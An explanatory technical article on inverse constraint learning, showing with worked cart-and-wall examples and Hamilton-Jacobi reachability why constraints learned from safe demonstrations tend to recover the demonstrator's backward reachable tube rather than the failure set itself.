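# Why Constraints Learned from Demonstrations Depend on the Demonstrator's Dynamics

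## What is the difference between a failure and a state from which failure is unavoidable?

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a safety rule from examples of safe behaviour. The algorithm receives recordings of a demonstrator, such as a human driver or a robot with a good controller, doing a task without breaking an unwritten rule, and works out what the demonstrator was avoiding. Some researchers call the field inverse constrained reinforcement learning because most of its methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

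Engineers want to learn constraints from demonstrations because many safety rules are hard to write as formulas. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway. The gap between cars can be short when traffic is slow and dense and the weather is good, but it has to be longer at high speed and in bad weather, so no single minimum gap works in all conditions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any ground that would flip it over. This rule is also hard to write as a function, although it is easy to state in words.

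An ICL algorithm needs the recordings, the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing, and a simulator or model in which to try out behaviour. It returns a constraint, a function that marks states as allowed or forbidden. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward has to be known because otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint would account for the same recordings. For example, a driver who takes the long way round a field may have met a fence or may like the view. If we know the driver's reward is for arriving soon, the fence is the only explanation left.

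The algorithm then compares the demonstrator's path with a planning agent's, and treats reward that the demonstrator could have earned but did not as evidence of a constraint. In the survey's illustration, the agent finds a straight shortest path to a goal on a grid, while the demonstrator went around. The algorithm marks the region that the agent crossed and the demonstrator did not as forbidden. The agent plans again and finds another shortcut, which the algorithm also forbids, and this repeats until the agent's path matches the demonstrator's.

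A learned constraint is appealing because it should be easier to reuse than a policy that copies actions. Such a policy goes wrong once it drifts away from the recorded situations and, as Liu and colleagues note, it transfers poorly to an environment with different dynamics. A rule like "do not touch the wall" ought to hold for any vehicle and any task. However, Qadri and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, ICL recovers all the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid breaking the rule, including those where it has not yet been broken. Because this set depends on how the demonstrator brakes, turns and accelerates, the learned constraint may not suit a machine that moves differently.

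### Two sets of states

A state is the list of numbers that describes an agent's situation at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. An action is whatever the agent chooses, such as a steering angle or a braking force. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as wind. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state, the action and the disturbance, together with the limits on the actions, so a car's maximum braking force is part of its dynamics. In continuous time the rule is ds/dt = f(s, a, w), where s is the state, a is the action and w is the disturbance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

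The failure set, F, contains the states that are themselves failures. For a robot among trees, these are the positions in which it touches a tree. The definition does not depend on the robot's engine or brakes.

Being outside F at the moment is a weak assurance. A controller that merely checks at each step whether it is still outside F can arrive in a state where no action will keep it outside for much longer, a point that *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes in defining safety for control. The definition of the safe set therefore looks at the whole future:

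S_safe = { s₀ : ∃ π_a such that ∀ π_w and ∀ t ≥ 0, ξ(t) ∉ F }

Here ξ(t) is the agent's state at time t if it starts in s₀ and follows the policy π_a while the disturbance follows π_w. A state is safe if some policy keeps the agent out of F forever, whatever the disturbance does. The remaining states form the backward reachable tube of F, or BRT(F), from which the agent cannot avoid entering F. BRT(F) trivially includes F itself.

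This definition treats the disturbance as an opponent, and sometimes it is one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, with one aircraft's controls as the action and the other's as the disturbance. When the order of moves matters, the usual convention favours the opponent. According to a tutorial by the CMU Intent Lab, the disturbance can depend on the agent's current action but not on later ones, and this small advantage makes the unsafe set slightly larger.

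### A cart and a wall

A cart on a straight track is a simple example of the difference between the two sets. The cart is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v, so its state is the pair (d, v). Its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second every second. Failure is contact with the wall, so F is the set of all states with d ≤ 0.

Under full braking the cart needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) metres, and no gentler use of the brakes can shorten the distance. The BRT is therefore the set of states with

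d ≤ v²/(2b).

Equality counts as failure here because a cart with exactly that much room comes to rest touching the wall. A cart that stands still or rolls away from the wall is in the BRT only if it is already in F. The table gives the edge of the BRT for three carts that differ only in their brakes, and shows what happens to each when it starts 6 m from the wall at 8 m/s.

| Maximum braking b | F | BRT edge at 4 m/s | BRT edge at 8 m/s | Starting 6 m away at 8 m/s, full braking |
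|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | d ≤ 0 | 1 m | 4 m | stops 2 m from the wall |
| 4 m/s² | d ≤ 0 | 2 m | 8 m | hits the wall at 4 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | d ≤ 0 | 4 m | 16 m | hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s |

F is the same in every row, but the boundary of the BRT depends on the cart's brakes as well as the wall. At 8 m/s, the BRT extends 4, 8 or 16 m from the wall for the three carts. At that speed and 6 m from the wall, the first cart can still stop, but the other two can't avoid hitting it, even though they haven't touched anything yet.

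Speed affects stopping distance more than braking strength does, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. LaValle works through the same example with a braking limit of 1 in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his 2006 textbook *Planning Algorithms*. He also considers a vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of about 193 m/s², nearly twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

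A disturbance works like weaker brakes. Suppose the cart can brake at b = 4 m/s², but gusts from behind can accelerate it towards the wall at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, only 2 m/s² of braking is left, so at 8 m/s the cart's BRT extends 16 m from the wall instead of 8 m. If the gusts could push harder than the brakes, no starting distance would be safe.

As b grows, the stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks towards zero, and the set of doomed states shrinks towards the set of states that have already failed. The two sets are identical for what LaValle calls driftless systems, which carry no momentum and stay put unless an action moves them. The difference is therefore easy to overlook when working with a nimble robot.

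With more dimensions, the BRT can also have a different shape from F. A robot moving in two dimensions can swerve around a small obstacle, so whether it can avoid a collision depends on its direction of travel as well as its speed. LaValle gives a more extreme example, in which a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. F is only the rock, but if the plane can neither turn round nor find a way through, the BRT includes the entire inside of the cave and the states outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in.

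### Computing the tube when the failures are known

If we know F and the dynamics, we can compute the BRT. The method is easiest to understand in discrete time. It starts with a list of all states outside F and repeatedly deletes every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list, until there are none left to delete. The remaining states form the safe set.

*Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) applies this recursion to a simplified drone that must stay between a floor at −15 and a ceiling at 15, with a speed of at most 10 and a change of speed of at most 5 per step. Two passes are enough to remove the states from which full braking can no longer stop the drone before it reaches the floor or ceiling. The same example shows that a small change in the dynamics can make failure unavoidable from a state that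 was previously safe. If the drone starts at height 0 with an upward speed of 9 and brakes fully, it rises to 9, then to 13, and then descends. If its speed carries it 20 per cent further in each step, the same braking takes it to 10.8 and then to 15.6, which is above the ceiling.

For continuous motion, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the list with a function. Let h(s) be the signed distance from a state to F, positive outside F and negative inside it; for the cart, h is simply d. The safety value function V(s, t) is the smallest value of h along the trajectory that starts in s at time t and runs until a final time 0, when the agent acts to keep that minimum high and the disturbance acts to push it low. In other words, V is the closest approach to failure under best play on both sides. It satisfies a condition called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

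min { h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max_a min_w ∇V · f(s, a, w) } = 0, with V(s, 0) = h(s)

Neither of the two terms in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. Because the first term can't be negative, V can't exceed h, which reflects the fact that the present moment counts towards the closest approach. The second term is the rate at which V changes along the motion when the agent picks its best action and the disturbance its worst. Where V is below h, the closest approach is still ahead and the second term must be zero, so V stays constant until the agent reaches that point if both sides act optimally. Where V equals h, the agent is at its closest approach now, and V may increase afterwards.

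As the starting time moves further into the past, V can settle to a function V* of the state alone, and the BRT is where V* is zero or less. For the approaching cart V* has a closed form, which Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, also gives:

V*(d, v) = d − v²/(2b)

With b = 4 m/s², a cart 10 m away at 8 m/s has the value 10 − 8 = 2, and it can indeed stop 2 m from the wall. The inequality is quick to check. V* falls by 1 for each metre of distance lost and rises by v/b for each metre per second of speed shed. Under full braking the cart loses v metres of distance and b metres per second of speed each second, so the two effects, −v and (v/b)·b, cancel. With lighter braking they do not cancel, and V* drops. (Derajić defines the wall as d < 0, so that a cart which stops exactly at the wall counts as safe. That moves only the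 edge.)

Besides marking the boundary, the function gives a safety margin, which is its magnitude. The action that achieves the maximum in the formula is the best evasive move, so a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, can use it directly.

V seldom has a closed form for realistic robots, so the standard method stores it on a grid of states. In the procedure Derajić describes, the solver first sets each grid point to its value of h. It then steps backwards in time, adding the rate of change under the best action and worst disturbance and capping each value at h, until the values stop changing. A grid with 200 points per state variable has 8 million points for three variables and 64 trillion for six. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) says this exponential growth confines the classical method to low-dimensional systems, and Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five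 or six state variables. That rules out grid solutions for a flying robot whose model includes orientation and rates of rotation.

Neural networks have raised this limit by representing V without a table. Training penalises the network wherever it violates the inequality at sampled states and times. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied such a method to problems with 2 to 50 state variables. On the two-variable problem, a pursuit game in which both players have limited energy, the volume of the network's BRT differed from that of a grid solution by 0.11 per cent. For the larger versions, they compared the network's predictions with simulated motion. Agreement of that kind is good evidence but not a guarantee because, as Derajić points out, a small error near the boundary can flip the sign of V and label a state as safe when failure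 is unavoidable.

All these methods start from F. An ICL algorithm has only the behaviour of an agent that avoided F, but Qadri and colleagues proved that its ideal output is the set these methods compute.

### Older names and conflicting terms

The concept is much older than its use in machine learning, and several fields arrived at it under different names. Viability theory, the subject of Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991), is the study of which systems can persist within given limits. Its central object is the viability kernel of a set K, which Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin define as the initial states in K from which at least one evolution never leaves K. If K is everything outside F and there is no disturbance, the viability kernel is the safe set and its complement is the BRT. Amine and colleagues call this safe set the maximal control invariant set.

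Roboticists instead named the states from which failure is unavoidable. The 2004 paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced that term for states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, and stressed that the definition depends on the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. LaValle's "region of inevitable collision" is the same idea. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* later adapted an algorithm for viability kernels to keep robots out of such states.

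Control engineers came to study the set of states from which failure is unavoidable through games between a controller and an adversary. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that this set is the region where the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is zero or negative, and gave an algorithm for computing it. In lecture slides, Mitchell (2008) described viability kernels and the time-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi approach as theoretically equivalent. They differ in their numerical methods and in what those methods guarantee.

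Terminology varies between papers, which can easily mislead a reader. Mitchell and his co-authors in 2005 wrote "reachable set", and some authors still write "backward reachable set", for what others call a tube. Bansal and colleagues use "set" for the states from which the system is in the target at exactly the final time, and "tube" for those from which it enters the target at any time up to then. If the target is a thin cable, a drone that is bound to clip it and come out on the other side before the final time is in the tube but may not be in the set. Safety analysis needs the tube, because a collision at any time is a failure. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, examined eight such constructions, forward and backward, and found that when the input works in the system's favour, as a controller trying to stay safe does, only the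 backward tube always gives the correct answer.

More confusingly, "backward reachable tube" (BRT) can also refer to good states. The target of a reachability problem may be a goal instead of a danger. The agent and disturbance then swap roles, and the BRT contains the states from which the agent can reach the goal, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) calls the dangerous tube "minimal", because the agent tries to make it as small as possible, and the goal-reaching tube "maximal". Many papers add no such label. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) defines the BRT as the states from which a car can reach its target without violating a constraint, and calls those states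 safe. Qadri and colleagues, writing about demonstrations in the same year, use the term for the states from which the demonstrator cannot avoid failure.

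## Why can safe demonstrations not reveal the failure set itself?

An agent that never enters F never enters BRT(F) either, so an observer who sees only safe behaviour can't tell which of the two sets the agent was avoiding. Qadri and colleagues put this fact into a lemma (their Lemma 4.1), which compares two optimisation problems. In the first, an agent looks for the policy π that maximises some objective P(π) among all policies that never enter F. In the second, it maximises the same objective among all policies that never enter BRT(F). The lemma is that the two problems have the same solutions:

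argmax { P(π) : π never enters F } = argmax { P(π) : π never enters BRT(F) }

"Never" covers the whole future and every disturbance that the model allows. The objective can be anything, such as speed, comfort or a preference for varied behaviour.

### The proof

This argument holds for any objective, because if the two rules permit exactly the same policies, the best permitted policy is the same under both.

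One direction is immediate. F is a part of BRT(F), so a policy that stays out of BRT(F) also stays out of F.

For the other direction, suppose a policy never enters F, but some disturbance brings it to a state s in BRT(F). By the definition of the BRT, whatever the agent does from s onwards, some disturbance can drive it into F. If the first disturbance acts until the agent reaches s and the second acts from then on, the policy enters F, which contradicts the assumption.

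Control theorists describe the same fact as a property of sets. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that the safe set is the largest region outside F in which a controller can keep the system forever, so an agent that never fails must always stay inside it.

The cart with 4 m/s² brakes, whose BRT extends 8 m from the wall at 8 m/s, shows both directions. While it is outside the BRT, it can't be touching the wall. Suppose it starts 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s and coasts before braking fully. If it coasts for 0.2 seconds, it starts braking 8.4 m from the wall and stops with 0.4 m to spare. If it coasts for 0.25 seconds, it starts braking on the edge of the BRT and stops against the wall. A driver whose only rule is "don't touch the wall" must therefore start braking in less than 0.25 seconds, just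 like a driver whose rule is "stay out of the BRT".

### A whole range of sets fits the same behaviour

The lemma has a stronger consequence for any set C with F ⊆ C ⊆ BRT(F). A policy that avoids BRT(F) also avoids its subset C, and a policy that avoids C also avoids its subset F. By the lemma, a policy that avoids F also avoids BRT(F). The rules to avoid F, C, and BRT(F) therefore permit exactly the same policies, so a demonstrator would behave identically under any of them.

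For the cart with 4 m/s² brakes, here are two such sets:

- C₁ contains the wall and every state in which the approaching cart has at most half its stopping distance left, d ≤ v²/16. At 8 m/s it forbids the last 4 m before the wall.
- C₂ contains the wall and every state in which the cart is within 2 m of it and approaching at 4 m/s or more. It lies inside the BRT because the cart needs at least 2 m to stop from such speeds.

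C₂ looks like a speed limit near the wall. An engineer who saw a learning algorithm output C₂ could reasonably conclude that the driver was obeying a speed limit, although the driver had no such rule. C₁ is the BRT of a different cart, the one that brakes at 8 m/s².

Both sets depend on speed. If we assume that the constraint depends on position alone, we can rule both out, because the cart can stand still safely at any distance greater than zero. But we don't get that assumption from the recordings.

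An ICL algorithm can also look for F in the higher-reward paths that the demonstrator turned down. However, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) points out that a forbidden path shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe, not which one. The paper's remedy is to change a small piece of a demonstrated path and keep the rest, so that any unsafe state must be in the new piece. This works well for an agent that can step aside and come back. The cart can't do that here, because any path that takes it into the BRT goes on to the wall. The evidence therefore fits equally well whether the algorithm marks the collision as unsafe or any of the earlier states from which the collision was already unavoidable.

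The ambiguity also extends into F itself. Chou and colleagues proved that if an agent moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the states that demonstrations can prove unsafe all lie in an outer shell of the unsafe set with thickness Δx. A simulated cart with a top speed of 8 m/s and time steps of 0.1 s, for example, moves at most 0.8 m per step. A wall 0.8 m thick with open floor behind it would produce the same behaviour as solid rock, because the cart can't get past the first 0.8 m without landing in it. In continuous time the shell shrinks to the surface. Uncertainty about the interior is usually harmless, since no agent that starts outside and moves continuously can reach the interior without crossing the surface. Confusing F with BRT(F) is more serious, because another agent may be able to safely use the states in BRT(F) that lie outside F.

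### More recordings from the same agent would not help

Demonstrations with better coverage would not solve this problem, though they do reduce a different, common error in ICL. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes that error. If the demonstrator avoids some safe states for reasons that aren't given to the algorithm, the algorithm's own policy will visit them, and the algorithm will classify them as unsafe because the demonstrator didn't. The learned unsafe set is then too large, because it includes safe states outside the BRT.

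The range between F and BRT(F) is different because a safe demonstrator can't visit the states in it. More safe runs of the 4 m/s² cart would never show it 6 m from the wall at 8 m/s. The theory of ICL in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) leaves out the states in which every action leads to a violation, on the grounds that the expert has no policy there to explain.

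In an experiment by Chou and colleagues, demonstrations removed most of the ambiguity about the unsafe set but could not remove all of it. An agent took the shortest safe path around a hidden U-shaped obstacle on a 5-by-5 grid, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. After one demonstration, 11,648 of these were consistent with the demonstrated path and with the shorter paths the agent had not taken. Two demonstrations left 48, three left 12, and four left 3. No further task could separate the last three, because every informative shortcut through one of the two doubtful cells also went through the other. The agent in this grid has no momentum, so the remaining ambiguity came from the reward for short paths and not from a BRT. The cause is still similar, because the doubtful states only ever appear together.

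Researchers who infer rewards instead of constraints have the same problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that several reward functions often fit the data equally well "even in the infinite-data limit". For ICL, *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by returning a varied collection of constraints that all explain the demonstrations, so that an engineer can choose among them using knowledge of the application. Most algorithms return a single set, so something other than the recordings has to determine which one. More recordings from the same agent would not provide the new evidence that recordings from agents with different dynamics would.

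### Demonstrators that enter the tube without failing

The lemma assumes that the demonstrator must avoid F forever, against the worst disturbance, and without exception. Real demonstrations often violate one of these conditions, in which case the recordings may contain states inside the BRT.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) requires the constraint to hold at every step from 0 to a final time T, and puts no condition on what happens later. In such an episode, an agent can enter the infinite-time BRT if the collision would come after T. It only has to avoid a smaller tube that depends on the time remaining and shrinks to F at the final instant, as Derajić explains. Under full braking from 8 m/s, the 4 m/s² cart travels 8τ − 2τ² metres in the next τ seconds, until it stops after 2 seconds. The edge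 of its tube is therefore 8 m from the wall when at least 2 seconds remain, 6 m when 1 second remains, 3.5 m with half a second left and 0.78 m with a tenth.

These demonstrations do carry information about F. Suppose that the cart earns its reward by reaching a line 1 m from the wall as soon as possible, and that the episode ends there. Braking would only delay the cart, so it crosses the line at 8 m/s. That one state rules out C₁, C₂ and the BRT, since all three forbid it. With enough episodes that end close to the wall at different speeds, only sets very close to F would still fit the demonstrations.

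However, this clue appears only if the demonstrator's task ends when the recording does. A simulated agent can cross the line at full speed because nothing happens to it afterwards. A human driver still has to stop, and so will stay outside the infinite-time BRT even in the last second of the recording. I therefore expect this clue mainly in simulated data.

 

The disturbance condition fails in a different way. A BRT is usually computed for the worst disturbance within an assumed bound, and engineers seldom know the true bound. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control*, a 2023 paper on controllers that plan for disturbances, explains that designers normally choose a conservative bound that covers every disturbance that might occur. The BRT they compute is then larger than the one the demonstrator faces. In the previous section, gusts of up to 2 m/s² from behind stretched the cart's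 BRT at 8 m/s from 8 m to 16 m. If the real gusts never exceed 1 m/s², the true edge of the BRT is at about 10.7 m, and a demonstrator can be 12 m from the wall at 8 m/s and still stop in time.

Such a recording shows that the engineers' tube is too large, but it gives evidence only about the wind, not the wall. The lemma still applies to the tube for the real gusts, and every set between F and that smaller tube still fits the demonstrations.

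A demonstrator may also take risks. If strong gusts are possible but rare, a cart that is 12 m from the wall at 8 m/s will usually meet still air and stop 4 m short, so an unsafe policy can produce a safe recorded run. Such lucky runs narrow the range further, but not down to F, because even with a headwind that adds 2 m/s² to the braking, a cart at 8 m/s needs 5.3 m to stop.

The third condition is that the demonstrator tolerates no violations. Many ICL methods set a limit ε on the expected total cost of a policy, where forbidden states or actions have a positive cost. Yue and colleagues call the constraint hard if ε = 0 and soft if ε > 0. The lemma covers hard constraints. For soft constraints, the answer depends on what counts toward the limit.

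If the rule allows failure in at most one run in a hundred, the equivalence still holds without disturbances, because every run that enters the BRT also enters F and both sets give the same count. Now suppose the rule instead limits the time spent in forbidden states, and the wall is replaced by a flower bed 4 m wide that the cart can drive across. At a steady 8 m/s, the cart spends one second in the BRT before it reaches the bed, then half a second crossing it. With a limit of one second, the cart may cross if only the bed is forbidden, but not if the whole BRT is.

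A demonstrator that uses such an allowance reveals something about F, because it treats the bed as costly but not the approach. But its recordings are harder to interpret, since a visited state may now be a forbidden one. Yue and colleagues prove that if some action the demonstrator never takes would have earned more reward, then the demonstrator's expected cost must exactly equal the limit. In that case the demonstrator has used up its allowance, but the result does not show where it did so.

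Finally, the lemma assumes that the constraint affects the demonstrator only by ruling policies out. But some agents react to an obstacle well before they have to. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots with a safety filter that limits how much of the remaining safety margin they can use up in one step. If a cart's filter limits each step to a tenth of the distance to the wall, and the filter cuts a step to 1 m, the wall must have been 10 m away. The paper derives a similar formula for a circular obstacle, in which the direction of the filter's correction gives the obstacle's direction and the limit on the margin gives its distance. A single observation is enough, provided the observer knows the obstacle's radius, the filter's settings and the action the robot originally intended.

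## Why does the learning algorithm choose the larger set?

Every set between F and BRT(F) explains a safe demonstrator's recordings equally well, so the choice among them depends on how the algorithm scores candidate constraints. The method that Qadri and colleagues analysed scores a constraint higher for forbidding states that a freely trained agent visits and the demonstrator does not. The demonstrator never visits the BRT, so a constraint that forbids all of it scores higher than one that forbids only F.

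### A game between a learner and a constraint

The method comes from Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task has its own reward, but all tasks share the constraint. Kim and colleagues treat the search for this constraint as a zero-sum game in which one side chooses policies and the other chooses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues write the game as two nested optimisation problems:

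Inner loop: π_k,n = argmax_π J(π, r_k) subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ, for each task k

Outer loop: ĉ = argmax_c (1/K) · average over rounds i ≤ n of Σ_k [ J(π_k,i , c) − J(π_k^E , c) ]

Here K is the number of tasks, r_k is the reward for task k, π_k^E is the demonstrator's policy for that task, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f over a run of policy π. If c is 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, J(π, c) is the expected time π spends in forbidden states.

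In the inner loop, the algorithm uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, or learner, for each task under the current constraint. Kim and colleagues enforce the constraint by subtracting a penalty λ·ĉ from the reward. They raise λ when a learner exceeds the limit δ and lower it when the learner stays below.

In the outer loop, the algorithm looks for the constraint that the learners violate most compared with the demonstrators. This comparison includes the learners from all earlier rounds, so the constraint still covers shortcuts that the current learners have stopped taking. The next round begins with the new constraint.

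The cart example shows how the outer loop scores sets that fit the recordings equally well. Suppose that the reward lies beyond a wall 4 m thick, and that the simulator lets the learner drive through it, as Kim and colleagues let their learner pass through the walls of a simulated maze. In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the learner drives straight through at 8 m/s. The demonstrator, which can brake at up to 4 m/s², coasts at 8 m/s from 10 m away to 8.4 m, then brakes fully and stops 0.4 m from the wall.

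| Forbidden states | Learner's time there | Demonstrator's time there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall only (F) | 0.5 s | 0 s | 0.5 |
| The wall and half the stopping distance (C₁) | 1.0 s | 0 s | 1.0 |
| The wall and the full stopping distance (BRT) | 1.5 s | 0 s | 1.5 |
| The BRT and a further 2 m | 1.75 s | at least 2.2 s | at most −0.45 |

The first three sets have the same effect in the inner loop. Only the outer loop distinguishes them, and it scores the BRT highest. Adding the further 2 m lowers the score because the demonstrator spends time there.

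Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints from the successive rounds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint by at most a small amount more than the demonstrator does. This amount shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee gives no reason to prefer F to BRT(F), because it covers a policy that runs under the demonstrator's dynamics, and both sets permit the same behaviour under those dynamics.

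### Theorem 4.2: one exact round finds the BRT

Qadri and colleagues prove that a single round of an idealised version of this game recovers exactly BRT(F) (Theorem 4.2). The idealised version differs from the game above by adding an entropy term to the reward and training a classifier in the outer loop to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's.

With the entropy term, the objective is

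P(π) = J(π, r) + H(π),

where H(π) is the expected total of −log π(a|s) over a run. H is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, so the best policy favours rewarding actions but gives every permitted action some probability. Liu and colleagues describe this as a model of bounded rationality, the idea that people often settle for a satisfactory decision instead of the best one. The theorem assumes that both the demonstrator and the learner maximise this objective, and that only the demonstrator knows the constraint.

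The round has four steps:

1. The algorithm starts with a constraint of 0 everywhere, so nothing is forbidden.
2. It trains the learner. Because of the entropy term and the lack of a constraint, the learner visits every state with some positive frequency, including the states in F and in the rest of the BRT.
3. It draws states s⁺ from the learner's runs and s⁻ from the demonstrator's, and fits the function c that maximises the average of log σ(c(s⁺) − c(s⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This function is high where the learner goes and low where the demonstrator goes.
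4. It marks a state as unsafe if its score is infinite.

The best possible classifier has a simple formula. Let ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) be the frequencies with which the learner and the demonstrator visit state s. Then

c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ).

In ordinary logistic regression, a state with learner frequency p and demonstrator frequency q contributes p·log σ(c) + q·log(1 − σ(c)) to the objective, where c is the state's score. This is largest when σ(c) = p/(p + q), or equivalently c = log(p/q). The comparison of pairs in step 3 has the same solution up to an additive constant, which doesn't change where c is infinite.

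Suppose the learner spends 10 per cent of its time in one state and the demonstrator spends 5 per cent there. The score is log 2, or about 0.69, so the state counts as safe even though the learner spends twice as much time there. In a second state, the learner spends 3 per cent of its time and the demonstrator spends none. As the demonstrator's share falls towards zero, the ratio of the learner's share to the demonstrator's grows without limit, so the score is infinite and the state counts as unsafe.

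By Lemma 4.1, the demonstrator never enters the BRT, so ρ_E is zero there while ρ_L is positive, and the score is infinite. Outside the BRT, the theorem assumes both frequencies are positive, so the score is finite. The BRT is therefore exactly the set of states with an infinite score. A collision state and a state from which a collision is unavoidable get the same score because the classifier's score there reflects only the demonstrator's absence.

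### Which assumptions matter

A real classifier can't output infinity, so engineers have to choose a finite threshold. Yang and Sibai train a network to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the demonstrator's, and penalise the squared error. If both contribute equally many states, the best output is (p − q)/(p + q), which is 0.33 for the state where p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, and 1 for the state where p is 3 per cent and q is 0 per cent.

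In two of their four test systems, Yang and Sibai treat a state as unsafe if the network's output is at least 0.6. With an ideal network, this happens whenever the learner visits a state at least four times as often as the demonstrator. The learned unsafe set can therefore include some safe states outside the BRT that the demonstrator does visit. Yang and Sibai report that their results are highly sensitive to the threshold.

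The algorithm also chooses the larger set partly because the theorem allows the classifier to be any function of the state. If the classifier for the cart could use only the distance to the wall and not the speed, every distance greater than zero could have a finite score, and the algorithm would recover the wall itself. Kim and colleagues recovered true constraints with a similar restriction. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and searched only among linear functions of its velocity or position. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit differed from the true limit of 0.75 by 0.006. This worked because they already knew which variables the constraint depended on.

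The strongest assumption is that the demonstrator visits every state outside the BRT. The entropy term gives every permitted run a positive probability, but that probability can be extremely small. In the standard model, which *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) also uses, a run's probability is proportional to e raised to its total reward. A route whose total reward is 10 units below the best one's is therefore about 22,000 times less likely. It would almost certainly not appear in 200 recordings, and a classifier trained on them would treat it as forbidden, like a route through a wall.

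Even unlimited recordings don't guarantee this coverage. For example, a robot inside a courtyard with walls on all sides and no gate could drive around forever without touching a wall, so the interior is safe and lies outside the BRT. But if no demonstration starts in the courtyard, the demonstrator could only get there through a wall, which is in F. The unconstrained learner does drive through the wall into the courtyard. The score there is infinite, so the algorithm marks the whole courtyard as unsafe.

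The entropy term spreads the demonstrator's runs only over states it can reach safely, so it does not by itself support Qadri and colleagues' inference that the demonstrator visits every safe state. The theorem also needs demonstrations that start in enough different states.

This problem can occur without an enclosed area. Suppose the cart can accelerate away from the wall at up to 4 m/s², the same rate at which it brakes. From rest beside the wall, it needs 8 m to reach 8 m/s. A cart that is 3 m from the wall and moving away at 8 m/s is safe, but it must have started either in a state of this kind or inside the wall. If no demonstrations start in such states, the learned unsafe set contains a mirror image of the BRT, with the cart leaving the wall instead of approaching it. This doesn't restrict the demonstrator, which can't reach those states safely anyway. But a cart that accelerates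 at 11 m/s² can safely reach 8 m/s within 3 m of the wall, and the constraint would forbid it from doing so.

### Excess caution from poor coverage

The learned unsafe set can be larger than F because of the BRT, poor coverage or both. Poor coverage can enlarge it even when BRT(F) equals F. Yang and Sibai tested a simulated robot that can stop instantly, so its BRT is just the obstacle, a circle of radius 1. They placed each goal roughly opposite the start, so the demonstrations passed close to the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly included the obstacle, but also open ground further away, where there were few demonstrations.

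Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, found the same error on a grid where agents move one tile at a time and have no momentum. One kind of demonstrator preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also some dry tiles that neither kind had visited. The share of safe tiles it wrongly marked fell as the number of demonstrations grew. With 20 demonstrations, that share rose slightly as the grid grew from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10, because the demonstrations covered less of the larger grid.

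Researchers knew about this problem long before Theorem 4.2. Scobee and Sastry pointed out that if every combination of states and actions is a possible constraint, the most likely constraint always forbids everything not in the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution.

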